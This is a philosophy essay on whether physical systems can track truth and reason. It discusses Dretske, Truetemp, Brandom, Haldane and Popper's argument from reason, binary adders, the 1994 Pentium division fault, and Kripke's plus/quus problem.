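Dretske's 1981 book contains the beginnings of an answer. A friend arranges to knock three times quickly, pause, and knock three times again. When you hear this pattern and believe your friend has arrived, Dretske says the information caused your belief, because the pattern both carries the information and produced the belief. A fly that takes off at the noise would have taken off at any knock that loud, so the information did not cause its flight.

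The worry remains, though. In a town without slugs, a coin's size and weight carry the information that it is worth 25 cents, and they also make the machine release the drink. By the same standard, the information about the coin's value caused the release, yet the machine is still insensitive to value.

His fuller answer, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), relies on distinguishing two kinds of cause. A triggering cause sets a process off, and a structuring cause explains why that trigger has the effect it does. *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (Dretske, 2004) gives the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) describes a house where the garage door opens on warm days because heat bends a metal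 strip in a thermostat and closes a circuit. This explains why the door opens at a particular moment, but not why someone connected the thermostat to the garage door instead of the furnace. The owner may have wanted to let the dog out, or may have done it as a joke.

Dretske argues that what a state indicates can be a structuring cause of behaviour. As Lockery and Stich explain, his main example is a rat in a Skinner box, a cage in which pressing a lever can bring food:

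1. When a light goes on, some state C occurs in the rat's brain. C indicates the light, because the two go together reliably, but it does not yet make the rat do anything in particular.
2. The rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and food arrives. Pressing it in the dark brings nothing.
3. After enough repetitions, C comes to cause the pressing movement, M.
4. C now has the function of indicating the light, and Dretske counts it as a simple belief that the light is on.

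On each occasion, the light triggers C, and C triggers M. A complete account of the neurons would explain this without mentioning meaning. But the training linked C to the lever because C occurred with the light and the food depended on the light. If C had occurred with footsteps in the corridor instead, it would not have come to control the lever. So what C indicates explains why C came to trigger M, even though only C's physical properties act on the muscles.

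A coin's value also explains the wiring of a vending machine, since an engineer chose those measurements because coins of that size are worth 25 cents. But this explanation depends on the engineer's beliefs, and beliefs are what Dretske wants to explain. Nobody chose the wiring in the rat's brain, and although a scientist chose the training schedule, a bush whose berries are edible only when red could train the rat in the same way.

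The appeal to functions also allows for mistakes, because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it, as a thermometer with a slipped scale does. If a fault in the rat's eye sets off C in the dark, the rat presses the lever, and Dretske can say it has a false belief.

### Objections to Dretske's answer

Ludwig (1993) objects in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* that C acquires its content only by coming to cause M. By the time C means "the light is on", it already causes M, so its meaning cannot explain how it came to do so. C came to cause M because of what it indicated earlier, before it had any content in Dretske's sense.

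This is a serious problem for anyone who wants beliefs to explain actions through their content. It is less of a problem for the claim that a physical process can be truth-sensitive, because C depended on the facts when it earlier served as an indicator. If that dependence explains the rat's wiring, then the facts affected what happens in its brain.

Those facts, however, are in the past. If the experimenter now reverses the arrangement, so that food comes only in the dark, the rat will keep pressing when the light comes on, at least for a while. In that respect, its wiring resembles the pins in the music box. But unlike the music box, which cannot set its own pins, the rat can learn again when the food stops coming.

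Ludwig also argues that a belief has no fixed effect that training could give it. If you believe someone has insulted you, you may return the insult, plot revenge or do nothing, depending on what else you believe and want. The rat's C has one effect, but a human belief can contribute to an open-ended range of actions, many of them new. Ludwig doubts that simple reinforcement could produce a state with such a flexible role, and he finds no clear substitute for it in Dretske's account.

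His other example is a person who came into existence five minutes ago. We would still explain why she opened a window by saying that she wanted fresh air, even though she has no history of learning for that explanation to refer to. A defender of Dretske can insist that her states have no content yet, but this is hard to believe when she can tell you why she opened the window.

Another common complaint, reported in *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), is that Dretske explains why states of one type cause movements of another type, when critics wanted to know how content matters each time someone acts. The paper proposes extending his account so that content plays a part in each separate case.

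Lockery and Stich are more favourable, finding that the account fits quite well with what neuroscientists knew about conditioning. Brains do contain states that vary with features of the environment, and artificially stimulating the right regions can produce simple movements. But they conclude that the account is a poor model of human thought and that its notion of representation belongs to animal psychology. Their verdict seems fair for the rat, but conditioning does not solve the separate problem of how the content of one human thought could lead to another.

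### Truetemp

The American philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a thermometer inside a person. In a passage from his *Theory of Knowledge*, quoted in *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue*, a surgeon implants a small device in the head of a Mr Truetemp. A sensor on his scalp, no bigger than a pinhead, measures the temperature, and the device causes him to think of that temperature. Truetemp doesn't know he has the device. *Belief Ownership without Authorship* summarises the case by saying that he has no evidence for or against having such a device and is merely puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much.

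When Truetemp believes that it is 104 °F, it is 104 °F, and he would have believed something different had the temperature been different, so he passes the first two questions. He seems to pass the third as well, since he understands his own thought, but he fails the fourth because he has no reason for the belief. Lehrer concludes that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature. If Lehrer is right, Armstrong's thermometer is not a sufficient model of human knowledge.

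A reliabilist can reply that Truetemp does know. The device is accurate, and his beliefs come from it in the right way, so it may not matter that he is unaware of it. We credit small children with knowing what they see, even though they can't explain how eyes work.

Lehrer used a version of this case to attack Alvin Plantinga's theory of knowledge. Plantinga's reply, quoted in *Plantinga's Curious Reply to Lehrer's "Truetemp" Counterexample* (exapologist, 2010), is that Truetemp has good evidence against his belief. Truetemp presumably thinks he is built like other people, he knows that they can't sense exact temperatures, and everyone he meets laughs at his claim that he can. This may explain why Truetemp seems unreasonable, but the laughter is an addition to the story. The reply also would not explain the case of a Truetemp who grew up alone and has no idea what other people can do.

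Others doubt whether our reactions to the case tell us much. *Reliabilism, truetemp and new perceptual faculties* argues that the story leaves too much out, and fills in the details from studies of real people who have gained new perceptual abilities. Gaining such an ability requires reorganised neural circuits and new skills, which a thought popping into one's head doesn't suggest. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008), in *The instability of philosophical intuitions*, found that people were less willing to say that Truetemp knows the temperature if they had just read a clear case of knowledge. A verdict that changes with the order of the questions is weak evidence for or against reliabilism.

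### Reliability and reasons

Philosophers in a different tradition accept that Truetemp is accurate but question whether accuracy is the right thing to look for. Wilfrid Sellars wrote that when we call a state knowledge, "we are placing it in the logical space of reasons" rather than describing it empirically (quoted in McDowell, *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*). He meant that knowledge involves justifying what one says and being able to do so. A thermometer's reading has causes, but the thermometer can't justify it.

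Brandom develops this view but concedes something to reliabilism. He imagines an expert who can tell Toltec from Aztec pottery at a glance but doesn't trust this ability, and always sends the fragments for chemical tests. Her colleagues have noticed that her first impressions are usually right. Brandom thinks they could reasonably say that she knew a fragment was Toltec before the tests came back. So he accepts that someone can occasionally know something without having a reason to believe it, which seems to allow that Truetemp could know the temperature.

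Brandom denies that all knowledge could be like this. Treating people as reliable means inferring from what they say to what is the case, which already involves giving and accepting reasons. In a community where nobody gave or accepted reasons, people could work as measuring instruments, but nobody could use the readings. Brandom also doubts that their states would be beliefs. Iron rusts in wet places and not in dry ones, and a parrot can learn to say "That's red" when it sees something red. Someone who believes that a thing is red is also committed to its being coloured, can't consistently call it green, and could defend the claim by pointing out that it is scarlet. The parrot's squawk has no such connections. In *Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*, Brandom attributes this distinction to Sellars and applies it to sentient animals as well as to instruments.

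Dretske, by contrast, designed his account partly so that a frog, a rat or his own dog could know things without being able to reason about them. Some of this disagreement is about the word "know", and the UC Davis notes suggest a compromise based on Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal knowledge, which needs only the right connection to the facts, and reflective knowledge. The thermometer has the connection that animal knowledge requires, though it has no beliefs. Sellars's and Brandom's objections are about belief and justification, so they don't show that this connection is an illusion.

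But reasons can also affect the connection itself. Suppose Truetemp's implant begins to drift, adding a degree every month. He will go on believing whatever it produces, just as the slipped thermometer goes on showing 23 °C in a 20 °C room. Someone who treats her impressions of temperature as evidence, and knows that evidence can mislead, might notice frost on the window and check.

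## A calculating machine that gets its sums right

A thermometer's reading follows the temperature because warm air acts on the mercury. Numbers don't act on anything, so a machine's correct sums need some other explanation. An electronic adder is simple enough that we can follow every step.

### Seven and five in volts

Computers write numbers in binary, which uses only the digits 0 and 1. Counting from the right, the places are worth 1, 2, 4 and 8, so 0111 is 7 and 0101 is 5. To add them, you start at the right and total each column, including any carry from the column before. You write 1 if the total is odd and 0 if it is even, and carry 1 if the total is 2 or 3.

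| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Write | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Twos | 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Fours | 1, 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Eights | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answer is 1100, which is 8 + 4, or 12.

In a circuit, voltages stand for the digits. In 5-volt TTL chips, an input below 0.8 volts counts as 0 and one above 2 volts counts as 1. The outputs stay below 0.4 volts or above 2.4, so a stray 0.3 volts picked up on the way to the next part doesn't change the digit, and that part then puts out a clean voltage of its own. Each part removes small disturbances instead of passing them on, so they don't accumulate along the chain in the way Dretske worried about.

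The working parts are gates, small circuits of transistors that act as switches. In a simple version, two switches sit one after the other between an output wire and the ground, and a resistor connects the output to the power supply. If both inputs are high, both switches close and the output drops to nearly 0 volts. Otherwise it stays high. Nine of these gates can be wired to produce the right digit and carry for one column, and thirty-six handle all four columns. If someone enters 6 instead of 7, one input wire goes from high to low and the output changes from 1100 (12) to 1011 (11).

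A short proof shows that the answer is right for any numbers that fit. In column i, call the two digits a_i and b_i, the carry in c_i, the written digit s_i and the carry out c_(i+1). The gates guarantee that

a_i + b_i + c_i = s_i + 2c_(i+1)

We can multiply each column's equation by that column's place value, 2^i, and add the equations together. Each carry between columns then appears once on each side, as an output of one column and an input to the next, so these carries cancel. Since no carry enters the first column, the two numbers add up to the value of the written digits plus the last carry at its own place value.

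### Rules that look only at shapes

Logic works in a similar way. Suppose a machine holds a list of sentences, and whenever the list contains both X and "if X then Y", it adds Y. To do this, the machine only has to find two matching strings of marks and copy what comes after "then". In elementary logic, "if X then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so if X and "if X then Y" are both true, Y must be true as well. A machine that starts with only true sentences will therefore still have only true sentences after applying the rule a thousand times.

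This property of rules, called soundness, explains how something that responds only to shapes can preserve truth. Metanexus' *Materialism, Mind, and Meaning* applies this to computers by noting that, with the right rules and the right starting point, they can behave as though they took meaning and truth into account. Soundness doesn't guarantee that the starting point is true, so if someone enters a false premise, the machine may well derive a false conclusion by valid steps.

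We could just as easily wire in a bad rule, such as adding X to the list whenever it contains Y and "if X then Y". From "if it rained, the street is wet" and "the street is wet", this machine would conclude that it rained, even if the water came from a burst main. Both machines obey the laws of physics. Haldane was therefore right that the laws of chemistry are not the laws of logic, but it doesn't follow that a physical process can't conform to both.

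Mays's *Can Machines Think?* (1952), a critical reply to the computing pioneer Alan Turing, describes how a logic machine of the time reached its answers. The machine listed every combination of possibilities and crossed out those that conflicted with the premises. Suppose the premises are "if it rains, the match is off" and "it rains". Rain or no rain, with the match on or off, gives four combinations. The first premise removes rain with the match on, and the second removes both combinations without rain, which leaves rain with the match off. Mays comments that "Insight does not come in at all", and compares the machine to a man who picks the Derby winner by sticking a pin in the racing page.

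Mays is right that this sorting involves no insight, but the pin is a poor comparison. The pin would have landed on the same name whichever horse was fastest, whereas the machine's conclusion changes when the premises support a different one.

### Haldane changes his mind

By the time C. S. Lewis quoted Haldane's 1927 argument prominently in *Miracles* (1947), Haldane had been a materialist for years. In his essay "Why I am a Materialist", Haldane recalled his old worry that thoughts which depend on brain chemistry are not guaranteed to be logical. According to *Haldane vs. Haldane*, the essay explains why he gave up idealism but does not answer the 1927 argument. In a 1951 preface, in *A Scientist Strikes Back*, Haldane admitted that Lewis could easily show that he had contradicted himself repeatedly. He explained that his thinking had developed and he now believed some of his earlier statements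 were false.

He withdrew the argument three years later in "I Repent an Error", an article in the *Literary Guide*. *Haldane vs. Haldane* relies on Benjamin Fain's summary of the article. According to Fain, Haldane pointed out that computers obey the laws of physics and still act in full accordance with the laws of logic, and that we can compare the brain to a computer. Fain's wording is very close to Popper's for the same counterexample, so it may not reflect exactly how Haldane put it.

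Adders and logic machines are a good reason to give up step 3 of Haldane's argument, but showing that the brain works as they do would take evidence about brains.

### Popper's revised argument

Popper accepted the counterexample but thought a better version of Haldane's argument could survive it. *A Revised Form of J. B. S. Haldane's Refutation of Materialism*, a section of his book with John Eccles, *The Self and Its Brain* (1977), presents that version as a dialogue between an interactionist, who thinks that minds and bodies affect each other, and a physicalist, who thinks that only physical things exist. Popper states his own view in terms of World 1, which contains physical things, and World 3, which contains the products of human minds, including abstract ones such as theories and the standards of logic.

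The interactionist argues that computers follow logic because people who understood a good deal of logic and mathematics designed them to do so. The physicalist agrees, but replies that nobody designed our brains. Natural selection adapted them, and success, failure and schooling then trained them, with the teacher acting somewhat like a designer. The interactionist accepts much of this, then asks, "If computers or brains may fail, what do they fall short of?"

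The physicalist suggests other computers, other brains or logic books. But these can contain mistakes, so he appeals instead to the principles that nearly all logicians are disposed to accept. The interactionist asks whether logicians accept these principles because they are valid, or they are valid because logicians accept them. The physicalist can't give the first answer without admitting an abstract standard, so he says that the standards exist only as dispositions in people's brains, which survived because they were useful. He adds that people can criticise and eliminate mistaken inferences. The interactionist replies that we do this by looking for counterexamples, and that the principle we rely on, that an inference is valid if and only if it has no counterexample, is abstract.

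He also argues that conformity to logic isn't a purely physical property. Two computers built very differently can follow the same logic, while a tiny physical difference can make one of two similar computers fail. The physicalist proposes to build a logical computer and define the standards of logic as the relations between its inputs and outputs, but the interactionist answers that this computer may break down.

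Popper seems right about this. If every adder had the same fault and gave 8 for 7 + 5, they would all be wrong. But the physicalist could have conceded more without losing the argument that matters here, because a naturalist can accept abstract truths about numbers, as the philosopher W. V. Quine did, and still hold that gates and voltages produce every answer.

The interactionist would say that this concedes too much, because he thinks abstract standards have effects in the physical world. If conforming to logic helps us survive, he thinks logic itself makes a difference to what happens. But logic could make a difference in a weaker sense, by explaining what happens without physically causing it. For example, every attempt to arrange thirteen stones in two or more equal rows of at least two fails because 13 is prime, but this fact doesn't exert any force on the stones.

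Machines can also correct some mistakes without consulting an abstract standard. In an essay of 1946, Haldane objected to Lewis's remark that the only way to put a wrong sum right is to go back and find the error. He had recently solved 7009X³ − 7470X² − 7801X + 516 = 0, an equation from the theory of mosquito breeding, by repeated approximation. One can rearrange it as

X = (516 − 7470X² + 7009X³) / 7801

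Putting 0.06 into the right-hand side gives about 0.0629. Repeating this with each new value leads to 0.06261. Each round shrinks an error to roughly a ninth of its size, so a small mistake soon disappears. Popper could still ask what makes 0.06261 the right value. It is right because it satisfies the equation, and the procedure reaches it whether or not anything in the machine represents that fact.

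In the last part of the dialogue, the physicalist follows the philosopher William James and suggests calling a theory true, or an inference valid, if it is useful. The interactionist replies that "1 = 1" is true but tells us nothing useful. It also follows validly from any informative theory, so a valid inference can lead from a useful premise to a useless conclusion. The interactionist accepts that logic as a whole is useful, but says physicalists can't appeal to this because they deny that such an abstract system exists.

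The example shows that validity and usefulness are different, but the physicalist may not need to equate them. He could say that a habit of inferring Y from X and "if X then Y" is a state of the brain, that the habit is useful often enough to spread, and that the inference is valid because it has no counterexamples. He would still need an account of validity, but usefulness would only have to explain how the habit arose.

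Popper concludes that materialism may be true, but that materialists have no right to claim the support of rational argument, because from a materialist point of view the standards of argument are an illusion. This applies to the physicalist in the dialogue, who denies that abstract standards exist, but not obviously to someone who accepts that they exist and denies only that they cause anything.

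### Deep Blue and the Gobi desert

Victor Reppert's argument relies mainly on the fact that people design computers. In *The computer objection* (2007), he considers Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He argues that its win was the result of physical causes alone only if the work of its programmers, such as the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, was too. Assuming this about the programmers means assuming what the argument from reason denies. He quotes the philosopher William Hasker, who says that a computer is no more an independent source of rational insight than a television set is of news.

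This narrows the claim at issue. Haldane's step 3 implied that no process settled by physical laws could be sensitive to truth. Reppert claims that such a process can follow logic only if a mind is ultimately responsible for it. Computers refute Haldane's claim but can't refute Reppert's, since people designed them. The Secular Web's *Causes and Reasons* (2024), which defends naturalism, accepts this. It points out that if we assume the programmers are physical systems, we don't need the computers to make the case.

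Hasker's comparison with a television set is harder to accept. A television shows what the studio sends it, and goes blank if the broadcast stops. Nobody on the programming team could have sent Deep Blue the right moves, and Benjamin could not have beaten Kasparov by choosing the moves himself. The machine found them by examining up to 200 million positions a second. The team's understanding of chess explains why this search produced good moves, but that understanding did not include the moves themselves.

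Reppert also imagines a world without chess, where two computers appear by magic in the Gobi desert and go through exactly the same physical states as two chess programs did in a real match. He says they would not be playing chess, because nobody would be there to make those states count as moves. An adder's output also has only derived meaning, but it would still change with the inputs in the same way if nobody read it, and the proof about carries would still describe the pattern.

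The historian Richard Carrier, a naturalist, argues in *Critical Review of Victor Reppert's Defense of the Argument from Reason* (2004) that beliefs with causes need not be false just because all false beliefs have causes. For him, the relevant test is whether the process that produces them is good at finding truths. In a later summary of his case, Carrier adds that nobody should expect each part of a reasoning system to reason. Gold rolls downhill when shaped into a ring but not when shaped into a block. Likewise, transistors carry out a logical inference when arranged correctly but compute nothing coherent when wired at random.

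This answers anyone who thinks that parts without reason can't make up a whole that follows reason. Carrier goes further and claims that engineers could build a circuit to replicate any rational inference. That is plausible for a deduction already written out in formal steps, but much less obvious for a historian's judgment about which of two witnesses to believe, where the hard part is knowing what counts as evidence. He also says that neurons work in essentially the same way as logic gates, which needs support from neuroscience rather than from circuits.

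Since computers all have designers, a naturalist might look for an example without one. The Secular Web describes birds flying between two rocks in a desert. Their shadows on the sand match their relative sizes, speed and direction. This is a good example of a match that nobody designed, but shadows don't reason. A full counterexample to Reppert would be an undesigned system that reasons, and the two sides disagree about whether the brain is one.

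### Is the match a pre-established harmony?

Someone could still object that the adder is right only because its designer arranged the match with arithmetic in advance, as Leibniz's clockmaker did with his two clocks. To test this, suppose someone enters 48,271 and 96,594, which nobody has ever added before. An adder with seventeen columns, using the last carry as an eighteenth digit, correctly gives 144,865. The designer didn't store that answer and may never have thought of it.

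Two seventeen-digit binary inputs can form about 17 billion addition questions. If the maker of the music box cut a separate cylinder for each question, at one a second, he or she would need more than 500 years. The designer of the adder had to get only eight cases right, one for each combination of two digits and a carry, and then repeat the same column seventeen times.

A designer's mistakes would also affect the two machines differently. The music box prints whatever its maker believed the sum to be. But if the designer of the adder believed that 48,271 + 96,594 was 144,855, the adder would still give 144,865. A mistake about one of the eight cases would matter, though. If the designer thought that the digit to write for 1 + 1 + 1 was 0, the adder would give 1000, or 8, for 7 + 5. So the designer's knowledge affects the answers through the rule for a column, and nobody needs to know the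 individual sums.

The designer explains why the adder tracks the right answers. The charge of pre-established harmony confuses this with the claim that the adder does not track them, which doesn't follow. An optician's work may explain why you can read a number plate across the street, but you can still read it, and you would read something different on another car.

Mays quotes the physicist Douglas Hartree saying that with a computer "all the thinking has to be done beforehand". That is fair if it means choosing the rule, but nobody worked out 144,865 beforehand. A related objection, which Metanexus traces to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace, is that computers only do what we tell them to. Turing's answer relied partly on his proof that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever finish, so even someone who knows exactly how a computer works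 may be unable to predict what it will do. The adder doesn't need to be unpredictable. Anyone with a pencil can predict its answers, just as anyone who knows the temperature can predict a thermometer's reading.

The circuit and the sums don't affect each other, so a critic could still compare them to Leibniz's two clocks, which agree without influencing each other. But Leibniz's clockmaker had to build both clocks, and nobody builds arithmetic. Once the gates follow the eight cases, the proof about carries guarantees that every answer within range is right. A designer could wire the columns differently, but couldn't keep these columns and make the answers disagree with arithmetic.

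Naturalists sometimes reject pre-established harmony for another reason. Carrier cites the philosopher Graham Oppy, who says that naturalists don't need it to connect mental states with brain states, because the two are identical. That may be so, but it leaves open whether those states match the facts.

### Kant on implanted agreement

Mays remarked that a machine with its program loaded has something like innate ideas, "inserted not by a benevolent Deity, but by a human programmer". Immanuel Kant had considered the version with a deity in the second edition of his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1787, B167–168). He asked why concepts such as cause fit the world as we experience it, and answered that we could not have experience without them. He then discussed a compromise in which our creator gave us dispositions to think in these terms and made them agree exactly with the laws of nature. He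 called this a preformation system, after the biological theory that an organism exists ready-made in the germ it grows from.

Kant's lesser objection was that people could assume any number of implanted dispositions. He thought the decisive objection was that the concepts would lose their necessity. "The sun warms the stone" means that the stone must grow warm when the sun shines on it. If a creator had merely implanted the concept of cause in me, I could say only that I am made so that I must think of the two as connected. Kant said that this is exactly what the sceptic wants most. I would also have no way to argue with someone who denied feeling the same compulsion.

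Kant's objection doesn't count against the adder's truth-sensitivity, because he supposes from the start that the implanted concepts agree with nature exactly. It concerns the last of the four questions, whether the system produces its output because reasons support it. Elsewhere in the book, Kant uses 7 + 5 = 12 as an example of a truth that could not have been otherwise. The adder can't give any other answer as long as its gates work properly, but that is because of its wiring, which is also why an adder with the faulty column can't give any answer but 8.

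Reppert raises a similar point in the comments on *Haldane vs. Haldane*: "Logic has necessary connections. Physics has none." He means that the laws of physics could have been different, while the truths of logic hold in every possible world. The gates could indeed have worked differently, but a physical system can conform to a necessary truth without being necessary itself, as the thirteen stones do. The adder still has no grasp that its answer has to be right.

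A designer could add a second program that prints the proof about carries after each sum, to show why the answer must be correct. But the machine would print the proof because of its wiring too, so Kant's objection would apply again. It is not clear that people are better off. Someone who follows the proof feels that the answer must be 12, but this feeling may be only a fact about how people are made. Kant thought it was more than that, at least for concepts like cause, because he believed he had shown that experience depends on them. Anyone who rejects that argument needs a different account of what it is to see that something must be so.

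In the *Prolegomena* (1783), Kant made a more practical complaint about the philosopher Christian August Crusius, who held that a spirit that can neither err nor deceive had implanted such principles in us. Kant asked how we could tell them apart from false ones from elsewhere. An engineer can check the adder's eight cases one by one, but the adder has no such check built in. With the faulty column, it would keep giving 8 for 7 + 5 as consistently as a good one gives 12.

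## A processor that divides wrongly: the Pentium fault of 1994

Intel's Pentium processor, launched in 1993, had a fault much like the adder's faulty column. It got certain divisions wrong in the same way every time. Engineers and mathematicians traced the fault to a few cells of a table. It is harder to say what made the answers wrong, since every part of the chip behaved as the laws of physics required.

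### How Nicely found it

Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor in Lynchburg, Virginia, was studying twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. *Pentium FDIV flaw* (Nicely, 2011) describes how he had several computers count the pairs and add up the reciprocals of their primes (1/11 + 1/13 and so on). He added a Pentium in March 1994. In June, his program's count of the primes below 20 trillion disagreed with the published figure. He spent the summer searching about 3,000 lines of code and found a fault in his compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for the chip. In October, with that fault out of the way, the Pentium's sum of reciprocals still differed from the sum from an older Intel 486. He traced the difference to a single pair of twin primes and found that the Pentium was getting 1/824,633,702,441 wrong.

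He then ruled out other causes. A second Pentium with a different motherboard gave the same wrong result, and so did a spreadsheet. The error went away when he switched off the part of the chip that handles fractions and very large numbers. A third Pentium, on display in an office-supply shop, also gave the wrong result. Intel's support staff could not explain the error, so on 30 October he emailed people who were likely to have other Pentiums to test. Intel's testers had found the fault months earlier. In December, after weeks of bad publicity, Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million.

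The standard example comes from Tim Coe, a chip designer who worked out the Pentium's method of division by studying its wrong answers:

| | Correct | Faulty Pentium |
|---|---|---|
| 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 | 1.333820449… | 1.333739069… |
| 4,195,835 − 3,145,727 × the quotient | 0 | 256 |

Anyone can do the check in the second row by multiplying the quotient by the divisor. In an introduction to Coe's *Inside the Pentium FDIV Bug*, Andrew Schulman tries it on a cheap eight-digit calculator. The calculator gives a quotient of 1.3338204, and multiplying back gives 4,195,834.8, which is 0.2 too low because it has run out of digits. Multiplying back the Pentium's quotient gives a result that is 256 too low.

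### Nine lookups

The 486 worked out quotients one binary digit at a time. The Pentium was faster because it worked in base 4 and looked up each digit in a table. Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, sets out the method. Let d be the number you are dividing by and p the amount still left to divide. The chip repeats two steps:

1. Use the first few bits of p and d to look up a digit q, which may be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2.
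2. Replace p with 4(p − qd).

If the digits are q₀, q₁, q₂ and so on, the quotient is q₀ + q₁/4 + q₂/16 + … Ordinary long division works the same way, with 10 in place of 4 and the digits 0 to 9. The negative digits allow for rough guesses, since a negative digit can correct an earlier one that was slightly too high, much as 29 is 3 tens minus 1. But later digits can correct only a limited error. Even if all the remaining digits are 2, they add up to only 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + … = 8/3, so p must never exceed 8/3 of d.

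The table had 2,048 cells, and five that should have held 2 held 0 instead. Coe's example reaches one of them. Dividing the first number by 2²² and the second by 2²¹ scales them to about 1.000365 and 1.5. The first eight lookups are correct and leave p at about 3.9427. This is just inside the limit of 8/3 × 1.5, or 4, so the next digit has to be 2, which would make the new p about 3.77. But the ninth lookup hits a bad cell and returns 0, so the new p is 4 × 3.9427, or about 15.77. The chip's format for p only covers values from −8 to just under 8, so 16 is lost and p becomes about −0.23. The remaining lookups return the correct digits for this wrong value. Losing 16 at this stage takes 16 × 2²² / 4⁹ off the number being divided, which is the 256 in the table above.

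A random division reaches one of the five bad cells, out of 2,048, only about once in 9 billion times. *The Truth Behind the Pentium Bug* (Halfhill, 1995) reports widely varying estimates of how much this mattered. Intel assumed 1,000 random divisions a day and estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would get a wrong answer once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold computers with Pentiums in them, estimated once in 24 days. It assumed 4.2 million divisions a day and argued that the pairs of numbers that cause errors come up more often than chance would suggest. As with the barn facades, how reliable the chip was depends on which cases we count.

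### What was wrong with the chip

The faulty Pentiums all gave the same results, whereas a toaster with a broken wire differs from others of its model. Halfhill says the Pentium's fault was not a hardware defect like an appliance's, and calls it "a software bug that's encoded in hardware". So if we compare each chip with its circuit layout, we find nothing wrong. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) argue in *On malfunctioning software* that whether software can malfunction as other artefacts do depends on the level of abstraction we choose, and the same seems true of the Pentium.

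Intel and its critics disagree about the level at which the mistake occurred. According to Halfhill, Intel said that an engineer prepared a correct table, but the script that copied it into the chip's design left out five entries. Ken Shirriff, who read the table off the chip with a microscope, rejects this in *Intel's $475 million error* (2024). He found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless. Together they follow a boundary that someone had drawn one eighth too low on the scale for p. Shirriff's explanation is more convincing, because a copying error is unlikely to leave gaps that follow the wrong line so closely.

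If Intel is right, the chip did not match the engineers' table. If Shirriff is right, the chip matched their table perfectly, but the table was wrong for division, which is what they wanted it for. The chip would then have contained the table its designers intended without dividing as they intended. *Computational Intention* makes a related distinction between what a specification says and the act of treating it as a specification. Anyone who treated the faulty layout as the specification would have to call 1.333739069 the correct output.

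### Plus and quus

The American philosopher Saul Kripke had raised this problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant another function, which Kripke calls quus:

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5 otherwise

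All your past answers fit both functions. For 20 and 30, both give 50, and for 56 and 56, both give 112. But if you meant quus, your answer now should be 5. You may well have added larger numbers, but there is always some number you have never reached, and the sceptic can use that one instead.

The faulty Pentium actually computed a function of this kind, which we can call "pentivision". It gives the same result as division for nearly all pairs of numbers, and whatever the faulty table produces for the rest. The chip never made a mistake in pentivision. Nicely's results from his first months with the chip fitted both functions, except for the few that turned out to be wrong.

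One reply, which readers made in the comments on Feser's *Kripke contra computationalism* (2012), is that we can open the machine. Shirriff examined the chip under a microscope and could tell what it would do with pairs of numbers that nobody had tried. Likewise, a machine that computes quus would need a part that detects numbers of 57 or more, and an ordinary adder has none. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks past outputs are our only evidence.

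Kripke's main point survives it, however. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) explains the argument from a lecture Kripke gave in 1984. Real machines run out of digits, overheat and eventually break, so none matches addition or division in every case. We call the exceptions malfunctions, but a machine malfunctions only relative to a program. A circuit that gives 5 for 68 and 57 is a broken adder or a working quadder, and the physical facts are the same either way. It doesn't help to say that the machine would have given 125 if it had not malfunctioned, because this already assumes it is an adder.

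Burgess says we usually overlook this because people design our machines for a purpose, and we can ask what the purpose was. But a naturalist can't say that brains were designed for a purpose. Kripke's target was functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of the role it plays, like a state in a running program. If nothing physical settles which program a brain is running, the program can't make a thought the thought it is.

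Kripke also pointed out that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can't multiply arbitrarily long numbers, even if it never breaks. It can add them, since it only has to remember the carry from one column to the next, but multiplying longer numbers takes more memory. So a brain with a limited memory would compute multiplication only in an idealised sense. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replies that a minor addition to the standard account of what it is to compute a function answers Kripke without circularity.

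### Ross's argument that thought is not wholly physical

James Ross, an American philosopher, draws a stronger conclusion in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*:

1. Some thinking has one definite form. If you add 11 and 11, you are doing something that would have given 44 for 22 and 22, and that fixes the right answer for every other pair, even those you would get wrong.
2. No physical process has one definite form in this sense. Whatever it does, it fits incompatible functions equally well.
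3. So some thinking is not wholly a physical process.

Kripke's sceptic says there is no fact about whether a machine adds or quadds. Ross concludes that it does neither, because anything that is really adding can't equally well be doing something else. He writes, "The machine adds the way puppets walk." He doesn't deny that machines get the right results, perhaps more reliably than we do. So his argument doesn't count against their truth-sensitivity, though it does bear on whether their outputs have a meaning of their own and whether reasons produce them.

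Critics of the second premise can say that a physical process includes more than its actual outputs. Ross argues that two functions may differ only in what the machine would have done in other circumstances. But the machine's structure largely determines what it would have done. The gates of an eight-column adder determine that it would have given 125 for 68 and 57, even if nobody entered those numbers. Ross replies that describing the mechanism in more detail never helps, because no machine can run through every case. That seems wrong within the adder's own range, where eight facts about each column determine all its answers. Beyond that range, he has to rely on Kripke's point that we can't tell from physics which departures from addition are errors.

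The first premise must then be that something in people does show this. People also make slips, lose their place and die before finishing a long enough sum, so a critic may reply that we only simulate addition too. Ross has two answers. The first is that we would have to give up logic and mathematics, which he thinks is too much to give up, since someone who merely approximates a valid form of inference is not reasoning validly. The second is that the critic's claim defeats itself, because you have to know what adding is to say that we never really add, and this is already a thought with a definite form.

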